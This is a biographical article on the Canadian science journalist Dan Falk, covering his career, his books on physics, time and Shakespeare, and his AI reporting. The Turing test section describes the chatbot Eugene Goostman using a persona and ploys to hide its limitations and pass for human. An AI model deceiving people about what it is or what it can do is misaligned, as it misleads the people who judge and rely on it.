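# The career, books and AI reporting of the science journalist Dan Falk

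## Dan Falk's training, radio work and freelance career

Dan Falk (born 1966) is a Canadian science journalist, broadcaster and author based in Toronto. He has written three popular science books, *Universe on a T-Shirt*, *In Search of Time* and *The Science of Shakespeare*, along with dozens of radio documentaries and hundreds of articles. Most of this work concerns physics and astronomy. Since 2012 he has also written regularly about artificial intelligence and consciousness, mostly through interviews with the scientists and philosophers who study them.

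### Physics, journalism and the CBC

Falk studied physics before journalism. In *Dan Falk*, a careers profile on the Canadian Association of Physicists' website, he dates his BSc from Dalhousie University in Halifax to 1989 (some reference works give 1990) and his journalism degree from Ryerson Polytechnic University in Toronto to 1992. He says he never has to solve a differential equation these days, but he kept from Dalhousie a sense of how scientists think, what they ask and what drives them, which he calls the starting point for any science writer.

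About six months after leaving Ryerson, Falk took his first job, as a part-time editorial assistant in the Toronto newsroom of CBC Television, part of Canada's public broadcaster. About eight months later the CBC made him a writer and editor, and he stayed another four years, until around 1997. He worked mostly on daily news, with an occasional science story. He has been a full-time freelance science writer since leaving the CBC.

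Falk made his name in radio as a freelancer, chiefly on *Ideas*, CBC Radio's long-form documentary program. Two of his *Ideas* documentaries, "From Empedocles to Einstein" and "Visions of the Apocalypse", won American prizes in 1999. On his website, Falk writes that he has made dozens of documentaries, primarily for *Ideas*, while UNSW Newsroom's *Canadian Science Writer Joins UNSW as Journalist-in-Residence* (2018) counted 13 feature-length ones for that program. Thirteen is the safer figure for *Ideas* up to 2018; the larger number presumably includes his work for other programs. He has also contributed to the CBC's weekly science show *Quirks & Quarks* and its technology show *Spark*, and abroad to Radio Netherlands and to *The Science Show* and *The Philosopher's Zone* on Australia's ABC Radio National.

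### The Knight fellowship, teaching and residencies

In 2011 Falk began a Knight Science Journalism fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The nine-month program brings working science journalists to Cambridge, Massachusetts, to do research and sit in on courses at MIT, Harvard and nearby institutions. Falk's class, the program's 29th, had 12 members from eight countries, according to MIT News' *2011–12 Knight Science Journalism Fellows named*. They included a Reuters environment correspondent, a policy reporter from the journal *Science* and the weekend editor of *The Cambodia Daily*.

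Falk spent much of the year on Shakespeare. He described the year to a student team from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, in an interview included in iGEM's *Interview Transcripts* (2017). He sat in on two Shakespeare classes, worked in the libraries and went to public lectures on many subjects. The only fixed duty he mentions is a pair of weekly seminars, on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons, with guest speakers mostly from MIT, Harvard and other local institutions. Much of that year's work went into *The Science of Shakespeare*, published in 2014.

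That same year he completed an MA at the University of Toronto's Institute for the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology. He later worked there as a sessional instructor, hired course by course, and developed an undergraduate course, "Science and Literature". The university's calendar lists a course with that title, *HPS270H1*, which covers the interplay between science and literature from ancient Greece to the present, including how major scientific shifts affected the writing of their time.

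Falk also hosts the podcast *BookLab* with the physics writer Amanda Gefter, in which they review new popular science books. Gefter entered the Knight program the year after he did (Knight Science Journalism at MIT, list of fellows, 2012). When Stephen Hawking died in 2018, they wrote an article for the magazine *Undark* recommending ten books on space and time for people who wanted more than *A Brief History of Time*.

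Two shorter residencies followed. From 22 October 2018 Falk spent three weeks at the University of New South Wales in Sydney as the fourth holder of its Ingenuity Fellowship, which the Faculty of Engineering offers to science and technology journalists from outside Australia. He planned to look at energy, artificial intelligence, quantum computing, robotics and space mining, among other fields. In February 2019 he began two months as Science Communicator in Residence at York University in Toronto, one of three people its Faculty of Science had picked for that year's program. According to York University's *Faculty of Science recruits three science communicators in residence for 2018-19*, the visitors look for untold stories in the faculty's laboratories and teach its researchers to communicate better.

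The hosts of such programs want attention for their research, and the Sydney dean of engineering said so openly. York got some in December 2019, when Falk reported for *Scientific American* on York physicists who had helped determine the size of the proton, a long-standing problem in physics. But Falk told the iGEM students that a science journalist's role is "above and beyond promoting science" and includes exposing problems when something bad is happening in a field.

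### Magazine work and awards

Falk has written for *Quanta*, *Undark*, *Aeon*, *Smithsonian*, *Nautilus*, *Scientific American*, *New Scientist* and NBC News's science and technology site MACH, and in Canada for *The Walrus* and *The Globe and Mail*. The selected articles on his website range from a 2001 *Boston Globe Magazine* piece on intelligent design to a 2023 feature on the Canadians who travelled to Australia a century earlier to test Einstein's general theory of relativity. In April 2003 he wrote for *Nature* about planets outside the solar system and why so few of them resemble those within it. In June 2020 he reported for *Scientific American* on experimental results suggesting that dark matter might consist of hypothetical particles called axions. In between, he wrote many guides to eclipses and comets. He has told interviewers that he writes differently for NBC's very wide audience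 than for specialist readers who want the details.

Falk won two broadcasting awards in 1999. The American Institute of Physics gave him its science writing prize for broadcast media for "From Empedocles to Einstein", and the US National Association of Science Writers gave "Visions of the Apocalypse" its Science in Society Journalism Award in the radio category. Falk also won the Canadian Science Writers' Association's separate Science in Society award, for his first book in 2002 and for a magazine profile of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in 2015. The short biography in Penguin Random House's *Dan Falk* lists the 1999 physics prize and the 2002 Canadian award but leaves out the American Science in Society award, so a reader could easily mistake the two Science in Society awards for one.

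The American Institute of Physics honoured him again in 2009, for "End of Days: A Universe in Ruins", an article about how the universe might end, published in *Cosmos* magazine in October 2008. Some lists include a third award from the institute, in 2011, for "Could Time End?", but this looks like a clerical error, since George Musser wrote that article for *Scientific American*. By 2018 Falk had also won one gold and two silver medals for radio from the New York Festivals, an international broadcasting competition.

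His main career honour is the 2019 Fleming Medal of the Royal Canadian Institute for Science (RCIScience), which has given the medal each year since 1982 to a Canadian for outstanding science communication. The citation, RCIScience's *2019 Fleming Medal for Excellence in Science Communication* (2019), covers his books, articles, documentaries and podcast, and praises the books for engaging both scientists and non-scientists. The institute's list of recipients, *The Sandford Fleming Medal & Citation*, includes Falk along with the broadcaster David Suzuki, the astronaut Chris Hadfield and, more recently, Hinton.

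### The 2021 feature on hype

In January 2021 Falk examined his own trade, science journalism, in *Why Do So Many Astronomy Discoveries Fail to Live Up to the Hype?* (2021), an article for Undark, the magazine that the Knight program publishes. Its main example dated from 14 September 2020, when an international team announced in *Nature Astronomy* that two telescopes, one in Hawaii and the ALMA array in Chile, had detected the spectral signature of phosphine in the atmosphere of Venus. On Earth that gas is usually associated with microorganisms. The next morning a British television host asked a planetary scientist outright whether there was life on Venus.

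Within weeks other astronomers argued that the signal might come from the Earth's atmosphere or from the telescope. Another team reanalysed some of the data and found no statistically significant trace of phosphine. By 20 November the journal's editors had attached a warning to the paper, saying that the original team had reported an error in the initial processing of the ALMA data and that the correction affected its conclusions. Even a firm detection would not have established life, because some unknown chemical process could have made the gas. The original team had acknowledged this, but many people who heard the news had not taken it in.

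Falk compares this with older cases. In 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope built to study the afterglow of the Big Bang, announced that it had found the imprint of gravitational waves from the early universe, which would have supported cosmic inflation, an element of Big Bang theory. The signal turned out to come largely from dust in our own galaxy. In 1996 NASA scientists presented what they thought were fossil microorganisms in a Martian meteorite, and President Clinton gave a speech about it. The eventual consensus was that the rock most likely held no fossils. Falk also mentions the 2011 claim of faster-than-light neutrinos and the 2010 claim of arsenic-using bacteria, neither of which survived scrutiny.

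A science story can also mislead when the finding is sound but its importance is overstated, as with water on the moon. In October 2020 NASA announced that an airborne observatory had detected water on the moon's sunlit side. Its press release noted that the Sahara holds 100 times more, but NASA's administrator still tied the result to plans for landing astronauts. Charles Seife, who teaches science writing at New York University, told Falk that scientists had known of water on the moon since the mid-1990s and that the talk of harvesting it for rocket fuel made no sense.

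An obvious remedy is to hold the publicity until other scientists have reviewed the work. The BICEP2 team instead held a press conference and posted its paper online the same day, months before a journal published it. A Stanford University video of a champagne toast to the result drew more than three million views. Brian Keating, a physicist who co-developed the telescope's predecessor, had defended the decision in a book because it opened the results to everyone instead of to a single referee, who might be a competitor. But he told Falk that the press conference was a big mistake. Natalie Wolchover of *Quanta* contrasted BICEP2 with LIGO, the detector whose team already had a peer-reviewed paper when it announced gravitational waves two years later. LIGO's discovery stood, but the Venus paper had also passed peer review, as Falk notes, so review before publicity is at best a partial safeguard.

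Falk himself writes that the "machinery of hype" depends equally on the people who do science, employ scientists, fund them and report on them. According to his interviewees, scientists compete for money and prestige, administrators push them to oversell, funding agencies want credit, and reporters need page views. Marcia Bartusiak, a veteran science writer, recalled that when she wrote an early story for *Discover* on meteorites from Mars, her editors wanted to cut the evidence against the claim because it made the story less striking. Retractions get far less notice than the original news. Seife laughed when Falk asked how the press had covered the later verdict on the Martian fossils; the story had "quietly faded away".

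Not everyone in the article accepts that Venus belongs on the list. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon thought that the team had been reasonably cautious, that correcting mistakes is how science works, and that even a wrong result would be useful if it led more people to study the planet's atmosphere. This is a fair defence of the scientists but a weaker defence of the coverage, which Wolchover was criticising. She had written on Twitter that the claim deserved massive skepticism and minor billing, or no story at all for the time being.

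According to the article, coverage should match the significance of the research, and reporters should tell the audience when the research is inconclusive. Bartusiak doubted that anyone could abolish hype altogether. Falk and the physicists Keating and Marcelo Gleiser warn that repeated letdowns will make the public lose trust in science, but none of them offers survey evidence for this. Falk names the Higgs boson and LIGO as two big announcements that held up, but he does not estimate what share collapse. His cases therefore show that some big announcements collapse, but not how often this happens.

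The Venus episode also shows a weakness in advice Falk gave the iGEM students in 2017. He told them to check a doubtful story against its original source or, if that was too technical or behind a paywall, against other media accounts. Agreement among several accounts, he said, was a strong sign that the facts were right. But in September 2020 outlets around the world agreed about Venus because they were all reporting the same paper and press conference.

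### Recent articles, and two questions about machines

Falk was still publishing on these subjects in the autumn of 2026. Falk (2026), in *New Clues to How Life on Earth Began*, an article for *U of T Magazine*, reports on Alan Moses, a University of Toronto biologist who suspects that life began with condensates, tiny blobs of RNA that can organize themselves. Moses and a graduate student, Jacob Fine, modelled such blobs on computers and argued that they can speed up chemical reactions. The claim under the headline is that scientists are "closing in on an answer", but Falk's text is more careful. He quotes Moses as stressing that the blobs are not alive and that nobody can go back and look, and he describes the debate as no less heated than before. Falk also reviews books for the *Literary Review of Canada*. Literary Review of Canada's *Dan Falk* lists his 2026 contributions, including an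 April piece on the search for alien life and "Cold Case", on the last ice age, in the November issue.

Falk's reporting on artificial intelligence involves two questions that people often confuse: whether a machine is intelligent, meaning it can solve problems and reach goals, and whether it is conscious, meaning it has subjective experience. On these definitions, answering one question does not settle the other, though researchers still argue about how sharply to separate intelligence from consciousness. In *The Elusive Self* in December 2026, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming objected that Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi had separated them too sharply in *Nature* that year by counting every capacity that cognitive science can measure as intelligence.

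## The three books

Falk published his three books in 2002, 2008 and 2014. The first is a history of physics. The second covers calendars and clocks, then memory and the brain, then the physics of time. In the third, Falk asks how much Shakespeare knew about the astronomy of his day.

### *Universe on a T-Shirt*

Viking Canada published *Universe on a T-Shirt: The Quest for the Theory of Everything* in 2002. Some catalogues give the date as 2004, which is when Arcade published the New York edition. MIT Libraries' *Year 144* (2011) features the book as its choice for 2004 but mentions the earlier Canadian publication. Calamai's review for the *Literary Review of Canada*, *The Theory of Everything*, lists Viking Canada as the publisher. A new edition followed in 2013, according to Falk's web page *The Science of Shakespeare*.

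Physicists have two very successful theories that do not fit together. General relativity describes gravity, and quantum theory describes particles and the other forces. Falk's *Universe on a T-Shirt* is a history of the search for a "theory of everything" that would cover both. It opens with a remark by the physicist Leon Lederman, who hoped to live to see all of physics reduced to a formula that would fit on the front of a T-shirt (quoted in Publishers Weekly). Foust (2004) pointed out that campus bookstores already sell shirts with Newton's F = ma, Einstein's E = mc² and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism.

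Falk expects the final theory to need abstract mathematics but thinks the ideas at its heart may be extremely simple. This is more a hope than an argument, and the equations already printed on T-shirts support it less than they might seem to. Maxwell needed about twenty equations in 1865, and later physicists reduced them to four by inventing a more compact notation, so a theory that fits on a shirt can still take years to learn.

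The story runs from Thales and the other early Greeks through Galileo, Newton, Einstein and Bohr to string theory, in which the basic ingredients of matter are tiny vibrating strings. Falk says string theory's biggest problem is energy. The theory describes how particles and forces behave at enormously high energies, and he writes that the largest accelerators are about a billion billion times too weak to probe strings directly. Physicists would need a machine roughly the size of the solar system. The Large Hadron Collider, which opened after the book came out, eventually reached about seven times the collision energy of its predecessor.

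Falk returned to the quest in June 2018 with an NBC News report, *Has theoretical physics gone off the rails?* (Falk, 2018). He wrote that some scientists argue theoretical physics has made little progress in 30 years, at least compared with the great breakthroughs of the twentieth century. But the entry in his list of articles also includes the question of where the field went astray, which assumes that it did. Those 30 years cover most of the time in which string theory has been the leading candidate, and Falk wrote his book in the middle of them.

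Reviewers agreed that the book was easy to read but disagreed about what was lost in simplifying the subject. Foust noted that Falk concentrates on people and leaves out most technical detail. He thought an interested layperson could follow the book, but that the later pages, on elaborations of string theory such as M-theory, would leave some readers wanting more and others confused. He attributed this to the increasingly mathematical nature of physics, not necessarily to Falk. *Searching for singularity* (2002), a review in the University of Toronto's student newspaper, The Varsity, was harsher. It called the writing excellent but the history shallow and at times almost patronizing, with too many assurances that readers need not worry about the details. Foust's explanation works for M-theory but hardly accounts for a shallow treatment of Galileo and Newton.

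The student reviewer objected most to the final chapter, where Falk considers what room a theory of everything would leave for religion. According to the reviewer, Falk concludes that science and religion have the same ultimate goal and that religion is less effective at reaching it. The reviewer replied that people also look to religion for meaning and wisdom. According to The Varsity, Falk does concede that a full account of matter, energy and the cosmos would probably reveal little about consciousness or the origins of life. The reviewer took this as a reason to drop the name "theory of everything". Falk thus doubted that fundamental physics could explain consciousness ten years before he began writing about consciousness regularly.

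The book won the Canadian Science in Society award for 2002 and the John and Margaret Savage First Book Award, one of the Atlantic Book Awards. Falk's web page *Universe on a T-Shirt* lists both, along with favourable extracts from newspaper reviews. The most specific is from *The Globe and Mail*, whose reviewer said they had not read a cleverer or cleaner account of the search for unifying principles.

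### *In Search of Time*

*In Search of Time* came out in 2008 from McClelland & Stewart in Toronto and Thomas Dunne Books in New York. The Canadian edition is subtitled *Journeys Along a Curious Dimension*, the American hardcover *The Science of a Curious Dimension*, and a later paperback *The History, Physics, and Philosophy of Time*.

In *In Search of Time*, Falk asks whether time is something that flows or a dimension like space. According to Publishers Weekly, he begins at a 5,000-year-old tomb in Drogheda, Ireland, that the sun lights only at the winter solstice, and then turns to the origins of the calendar. People took the year, the month and the day from the sky, but these units do not divide evenly into one another. Twelve lunar months last about 354 days, 11 days less than a solar year. A society can manage with a calendar based on either the sun or the moon, but Easter depends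 on both because it falls on the first Sunday after the first full moon of spring. In Falk's account, reconciling the two calendars became a major concern only when the Catholic Church had to set such dates.

The Julian calendar, which the Church inherited from Rome, made this harder. Its average year was about 11 minutes too long, an error of one day every 128 years, and the spring equinox slipped ten days between the fourth century and 1582. That year, Pope Gregory XIII cut ten days from October and introduced the Gregorian calendar, which drops three leap years in every four centuries. Falk's history continues to atomic clocks and leap seconds, which are a similar but smaller correction. Atomic clocks are steadier than Earth's rotation, so timekeepers have occasionally added a second to keep the two in step.

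After clocks, Macmillan's *In Search of Time* outlines a discussion of memory, the brain's "bridge across time", in which Falk asks whether only humans can recall the past and imagine the future. He then turns to time travel and its paradoxes, the beginning and possible end of time, and finally the puzzle of time's flow. People say that time flows like a river, but according to Penguin Random House Canada's *In Search of Time*, the river seems to become a mirage when they try to examine the flow.

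This last puzzle involves both physics and the mind. In relativity, time is a fourth dimension alongside the three of space, and observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening now. The equations assign a time to every event, but they don't single out one time as the present or include anything that makes the present move. If they describe time completely, time does not flow, and the feeling that it does must come from how brains work. Some physicists reply that the equations leave something out. Falk was still following the dispute in July 2016, when he reported for *Quanta* on a meeting of physicists and philosophers at the Perimeter Institute in Ontario. He had covered the brain's side of the question in a January 2013 article for *Smithsonian* on whether people have a "biological stopwatch".

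*In Search of Time* already deals with consciousness, but mainly with the sense that time passes. Promotional text for the book, reproduced in Bobulate's *In Search of Time*, goes further and calls time "the very foundation of conscious experience". Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why a brain has any experience at all.

The book and Falk's prize-winning *Cosmos* article appeared in the same month, and both discuss the end of the universe. Falk told the American Institute of Physics he was intrigued that the universe's fate billions of years from now is clearer than our civilization's a few centuries ahead. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, called Falk "a riveting writer" in an endorsement. *In Search of Time* (2011), an online review, was favorable but criticized the typesetting of the New York edition, in which asterisks pointed to footnotes on the previous page and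 lines broke off halfway. The reviewer supposed that nobody had read the proofs.

### *The Science of Shakespeare*

Thomas Dunne Books published *The Science of Shakespeare* in April 2014, the month of Shakespeare's 450th birthday, and Goose Lane Editions published it in Canada. Falk did much of the research during his Knight fellowship, but his interest went back to the mid-1990s, when he heard the astronomer Peter Usher present an unusual theory about *Hamlet* at an American Astronomical Society conference.

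Shakespeare was born in 1564, 21 years after Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes around the sun, and he was still writing when Galileo published his first telescopic discoveries in 1610. Falk wanted to know whether any of this had reached the plays. Much of the first half of the book is about the science itself. Falk told Mirsky (2014), in the *Scientific American* podcast *Shakespeare and Science, Part 1*, that the only fiction is the prologue, where he invents a conversation between the boy Shakespeare and his father as they look at a new star.

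Shakespeare's lines about the heavens rarely make clear which view of the cosmos he held. In *Troilus and Cressida*, Ulysses describes "the glorious planet Sol" as enthroned among the others. Critics disagree about what this implies, as Falk (2014) describes in *What Shakespeare Knew about Science*, an excerpt from the book. E. M. W. Tillyard used the speech in the 1940s to argue that Shakespeare's age was still medieval, and the editor David Bevington labels the line "a Ptolemaic conception", after the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre. Jonathan Bate of Oxford notes that the emphasis on the sun may hint at Copernicus. The speech is compatible with both readings because it calls the sun a planet, as in Ptolemy's system, but also gives it a throne, which suits the Copernican one.

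In the opening scene of *Hamlet*, a guard on the battlements of Elsinore tells Horatio when the ghost last appeared. The bell was striking one, and "yond same star that's westward from the pole" had moved to where it now shines. The pole is the North Star. Identifying the star west of it at one in the morning also requires knowing the time of year, and scholars point to November. The old king died about two months earlier while napping in his garden, presumably in mild weather, and the guards now complain of bitter cold.

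Falk checked the scholarly editions and found guesses such as the bright star Capella or a planet. He told Mirsky, in *Shakespeare and Science, Part 2*, that neither works. Capella would have been too high in the sky for anyone to call it westward. Planets keep to one line across the sky, the ecliptic, which does not pass near the pole. The constellation Cassiopeia is in about the right place, but its five main stars are almost equally bright, so nobody would pick out one to tell the time by.

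Donald Olson, an astronomer who investigates the skies in art and literature, proposed an answer: a supernova, or exploding star, that appeared in Cassiopeia in November 1572 and took about a year to fade. Shakespeare was only eight at the time, but Falk notes that Holinshed's *Chronicles*, which Shakespeare certainly used, describes the supernova and could have reminded him of it.

Falk calls Olson's theory fairly plausible and a better guess than the others, though not proof. That seems about right. Shakespeare may have made the star up, as Falk acknowledges, and the November date depends heavily on the king's nap. Ruling out the other candidates also works only if Shakespeare cared where real stars stand at one in the morning, which is close to what the argument is meant to establish. Even if Olson is right, the line shows only that Shakespeare remembered a famous sight, not that he knew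 why it troubled astronomers, who had inherited the belief that no new stars could appear.

In a cover story for *New Scientist* on 19 April 2014, Falk described a range of possible links between Shakespeare and astronomy. Few would dispute the most modest one, that Shakespeare was familiar with the night sky, because the plays contain so many eclipses, comets and stars. The most extravagant is that *Hamlet* is an allegory about competing visions of the cosmos. Falk accepts the modest one and goes somewhat further. He told Smithsonian magazine in an interview, *Was Shakespeare Aware of the Scientific Discoveries of His Time?* (2014), that Shakespeare was at least aware of some of the new discoveries and used them as material, but without the open interest that John Donne and John Milton showed.

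His case for this depends largely on who knew whom. Thomas Digges, the first to popularise Copernicus in English, had lived a few houses from Shakespeare in London. One of Digges's sons wrote a poem for the First Folio, the 1623 collection of Shakespeare's plays, and Digges's widow married a man whom Shakespeare named in his will. Actors whom Shakespeare knew had performed at Elsinore, within sight of the island where the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had his observatory. Tycho also sent colleagues in England a portrait of himself framed by family crests, two of which bear the names Rosencrans and Guildensteren. Both families were prominent in Denmark, however, and Shakespeare could have learned the names from the actors instead. Falk told Mirsky that none of this was hard-and-fast truth.

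Falk thinks *Cymbeline* has a stronger link to astronomy than *Hamlet* does. In the last act, the god Jupiter descends on an eagle after four ghosts have moved in a circle. Scholars date the play to 1610, within months of Galileo's announcement that four moons circle Jupiter. Falk found only three people who had written about the parallel: Usher and the literary scholars Scott Maisano and John Pitcher. He calls it "very, very suggestive" but not proof. The stage direction weakens the parallel because, as Falk quoted it to Mirsky, the ghosts circle the sleeping hero, Posthumus, rather than Jupiter. Library Journal's review of *The Science of Shakespeare* mentions ghosts "dancing around Jupiter", which makes the match look closer than it is.

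Usher reads *Hamlet* as an allegory about astronomy. He began with the fact that the play's villain, Claudius, shares a name with Claudius Ptolemy. In his reading, Hamlet stands for Digges and the Copernican system, and Rosencrantz and Guildenstern stand for Tycho, who had the planets circle the sun and the sun circle the Earth. Usher takes Hamlet's phrase "a king of infinite space" as a reference to Digges, whose diagram of the heavens showed stars extending outward without a boundary. Usher (1999), in *Hamlet's Transformation*, concluded that Shakespeare knew of the revolutions in astronomy and sided with Copernicus and Digges.

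Falk called Usher's theory extravagant and said that he was "not really willing to embrace" it, because Shakespeare was a businessman who wrote quickly to fill a theatre and was not trying to teach astronomy. He does defend Usher for prompting others to look at the plays again. To put the theory in perspective, he lists eight titles of conference papers on Shakespeare in his book, five real and three invented, and invites readers to spot the fakes. One of the real papers is about Macbeth's indigestion. Falk told Mirsky that anyone who dismissed Usher merely for sounding far-fetched would have to dismiss about two-thirds of current Shakespeare scholarship. The comparison is fair to Usher himself, but it doesn't support his theory, because a determined reader with enough characters and astronomers to choose from can find matches in many plays.

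According to Falk, most professional scholars find the allegory extravagant or worse, though Maisano and Pitcher credit Usher with raising useful questions. The milder claim has divided writers too. Commissariat and Harris (2014), reviewing new books for *Physics World*, noted that Falk contradicted most accounts, in which Shakespeare appears uninspired by the science of his time or even ignorant of it. Rowan-Robinson, in *Shakespeare's Universe*, sees a direct link between Shakespeare and leading Copernicans. Campion (2014) instead traces key passages to classical Athenian astronomy and argues that they are pre-Galilean, as most of the plays were written before 1610. This argument does not settle the question for *Cymbeline* or rule out Copernicus, whose theory had been in print since 1543 and in Digges's English since 1576.

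## How he came to write about artificial intelligence

Falk began reporting on artificial intelligence in 2012, nearly two years before *The Science of Shakespeare* was published. In June he reported for *New Scientist* from a contest between people and chatbots at Bletchley Park, the English estate where Alan Turing broke codes during the Second World War. *Telling the Humans from the Machines* (Falk, 2012) announced that report on 29 June. Falk leaves the report off the list of articles on his website, where the earliest on AI are "The Dawn of the Thinking Machine", in *The Telegraph* on 21 August, and a *Slate* piece on whether the Internet could become conscious, on 20 September. Both appeared soon after his Knight year.

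Falk went to Bletchley Park to judge a Turing test. In *What It's Like to Judge the Turing Test*, a reprint of his *New Scientist* report, he writes that he was anxious to find out what judging was like and signed up months in advance. He probably signed up during his MIT fellowship, but he gives curiosity as his only reason and does not mention MIT, so the fellowship may have had nothing to do with it.

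### Judging the Turing test

The event took place on 23 June 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth. In a 1950 paper, Turing had set aside the question of whether machines can think, which he considered meaningless, and proposed testing whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with unseen correspondents and decides which are human. Turing guessed that by 2000 an average judge would be wrong at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes of conversation.

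At Bletchley Park, 30 judges held about 150 conversations with 25 hidden people and five programs. Judges talked to either one correspondent or two at once on a split screen. The programs were Cleverbot, Elbot, Eugene Goostman, JFRED and Ultra Hal, according to the blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* Eugene, which imitated a 13-year-old boy, did best. It fooled the judges 29.2 percent of the time, according to an extract from Falk's *Telegraph* article in *Nearing the Turing Test* (Gianchandani, 2012), a post on a computing blog.

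Falk thought a correspondent was almost certainly a machine if it changed the subject abruptly or couldn't answer a simple question. When he typed a joke, one started talking about hamburgers. Strong opinions convinced him that a correspondent was human: one wanted George Lucas shot for the *Star Wars* prequels, and another complained that The Who "went too stadium". He was less sure about others. One had heard great things about Canada, "except that Quebec is very French", and Falk could not tell whether this came from a program that had skimmed Wikipedia or a tired human. Because of such doubts, judging how good a score of 29.2 percent is also requires knowing how often the judges took real people for machines.

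The organizers ran the test again with the same five programs on 7 June 2014, at the Royal Society in London. Eugene convinced 33 percent of the judges, and Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading announced that a machine had passed for the first time. Eugene's score had risen by less than four percentage points, but it was now above 30 percent, a figure Turing had offered as a forecast, not a pass mark. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, sets the stricter condition that the judges must do no better than chance. The judges in London had identified Eugene correctly almost 70 percent of the time.

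Falk, too, urged caution in Smithsonian magazine's *The Turing Test Measures Something, But It's Not "Intelligence"*. He describes a "mannequin effect", in which a shopper who brushes against a mannequin may apologize to it, but only if the encounter is very short. The test's five-minute conversations favour the machine in the same way. The persona of the chatbot Eugene also helps, because judges forgive a flippant Ukrainian teenager for gaps in his English and his knowledge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked Eugene how many legs a camel has and how many an ant has, and got "Something between 2 and 4" both times.

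Most of the people Falk quotes thought that passing the test would prove little. Pat Hayes, a computer scientist in Florida, called it a test of being a successful liar. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that Eugene used ploys to hide its limitations. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University said that human intelligence lies in the range of things people can do, which a test of conversation alone would miss. But Hayes also suggested that machines had already passed, because anyone from 1950 who talked to Siri, the iPhone's assistant, would take it for a person. If so, the result depends on what a judge expects of machines, and the test gets harder to pass as people get used to them.

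The *Smithsonian* article ends with Falk's own forecast. He wrote that conversation was unlikely to be where AI would shine most brightly, and that anyone looking for a chat should find a real human. He was right that speech recognition and translation were improving fast, but wrong about conversation. Many people now associate AI with conversation because of large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models have passed Turing's test by many measures, according to Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*. Any of them could produce the remarks about Lucas and The Who that convinced Falk in 2012.

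### The Hinton profile

In June 2015, Falk profiled Geoffrey Hinton for University of Toronto Magazine. In the profile, "Getting Smarter", he explained how neural networks, which include large language models, learn. The profile won him a Canadian award that came with $1,000, according to the Canadian Science Writers' Association's *CSWA Science in Society Award Winners!* (2016).

A neural network is a program of many simple linked units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the links. Each unit adds up the signals it receives from others, giving more weight to those from strong links, and switches on if the total is high enough. Falk uses the example of recognizing a face. Two spots with lines above them might be eyes, but that is very uncertain. If a dark horizontal patch below them could be a mouth, the whole thing could be a face, and a nose and hair make that almost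 certain. Suppose a "face" unit needs a total of 1 to switch on, and gets 0.6 from a unit that detects eyes and 0.6 from a unit that detects mouths. It switches on only when it receives both signals.

The network learns those numbers from examples instead of having a programmer choose them. It starts with arbitrary ones, guesses what is in a picture, and then receives the right answer. The training procedure slightly weakens the links that led it to mistake a wall socket for a face, or strengthens the links that would have helped it recognize a face it missed. After enough pictures, errors become rare. Hinton described the same process for translation, in which the network predicts the first French word of a sentence, is given the correct one, and goes on to predict the next.

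Falk traces the revival of neural networks to two papers that Hinton published in 2006, which showed how to train a network one layer at a time. Hinton and two students convinced many other researchers in 2012, when their program won a contest to recognize 1,000 kinds of object in more than a million images. But they trained all the program's layers together, so faster computers and larger collections of pictures probably mattered more than the 2006 method. Falk is also generous when he writes that Hinton "pretty much invented" deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

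The networks of 2015 still made odd mistakes. Hinton showed Falk a picture of three kinds of pizza slices on a stove, which the software captioned "Two pizzas on top of a stove-top oven". Hinton thought this was close. He expected machines to become truly intelligent, not just to sound clever. He said machine learning would transform everything, "and quite soon", and thought the social changes would do more good than harm. He dismissed objections based on consciousness, which he called a pre-scientific term, like the "life force" that biologists once thought separated living from non-living matter.

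Falk also discusses risk in his own voice in the profile, writing that machines may improve our lives, "but they can also take lives". He mentions a United Nations conference in Geneva that spring on drones that could attack without direct human involvement. Hinton refused money from the US military but knew that he could not stop it from using his ideas. Falk does not argue for or against regulating AI in the profile, his *Quanta* feature, or his interviews with Marcus and the psychologist Paul Bloom.

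Hinton has since become far more worried than he was in 2015. In May 2023 he left his part-time job at Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within three decades, a figure based on personal judgement rather than calculation. He reasoned that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and the only example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother. Both his earlier optimism and his later alarm start from the belief that machines really will be smart.

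Hinton's statements on consciousness seem to have changed even more. In January 2025 the broadcaster Andrew Marr asked him on LBC radio whether AI might already be conscious, and he said yes. He asked listeners to imagine replacing one brain cell with an artificial part that responds to signals in exactly the same way. The person would surely stay conscious, he argued, and the same should hold for each further replacement. If this argument works, it shows that an artificial copy of a brain could be conscious, but not that a chatbot is, because nobody built a chatbot by copying a brain cell by cell. Hinton has been fairly consistent in denying that people have some special inner ingredient that machines must lack, which he also denied in 2015.

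### AI in science, and Marcus's doubts

By 2019 neural networks had spread to physics and astronomy, the subjects Falk knew best. In his Quanta Magazine feature *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Science* (2019), he considered whether scientists do anything that machines cannot. His main example was the astrophysicist Kevin Schawinski's work with two colleagues in Zurich on how galaxies change. Their program reduced each galaxy image to a set of abstract features, from which it could redraw the galaxy. When Schawinski altered the features that corresponded to crowded surroundings, the galaxies turned redder and their stars bunched towards the centre.

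Real galaxies do this too, and astronomers wanted to know why. Schawinski considered two explanations: more dust, or less star formation, which leaves older and redder stars. He altered the features for each in turn. Reducing star formation matched the reddening, but adding dust did not. He called the method a third way of doing science, between observation and simulation. David Hogg, a cosmologist at New York University, regarded it as a sophisticated form of observation. Hogg seems to have the better case, because the program worked from patterns already in the images and Schawinski had to supply both explanations. If the real cause had been something else, this comparison would not have revealed it.

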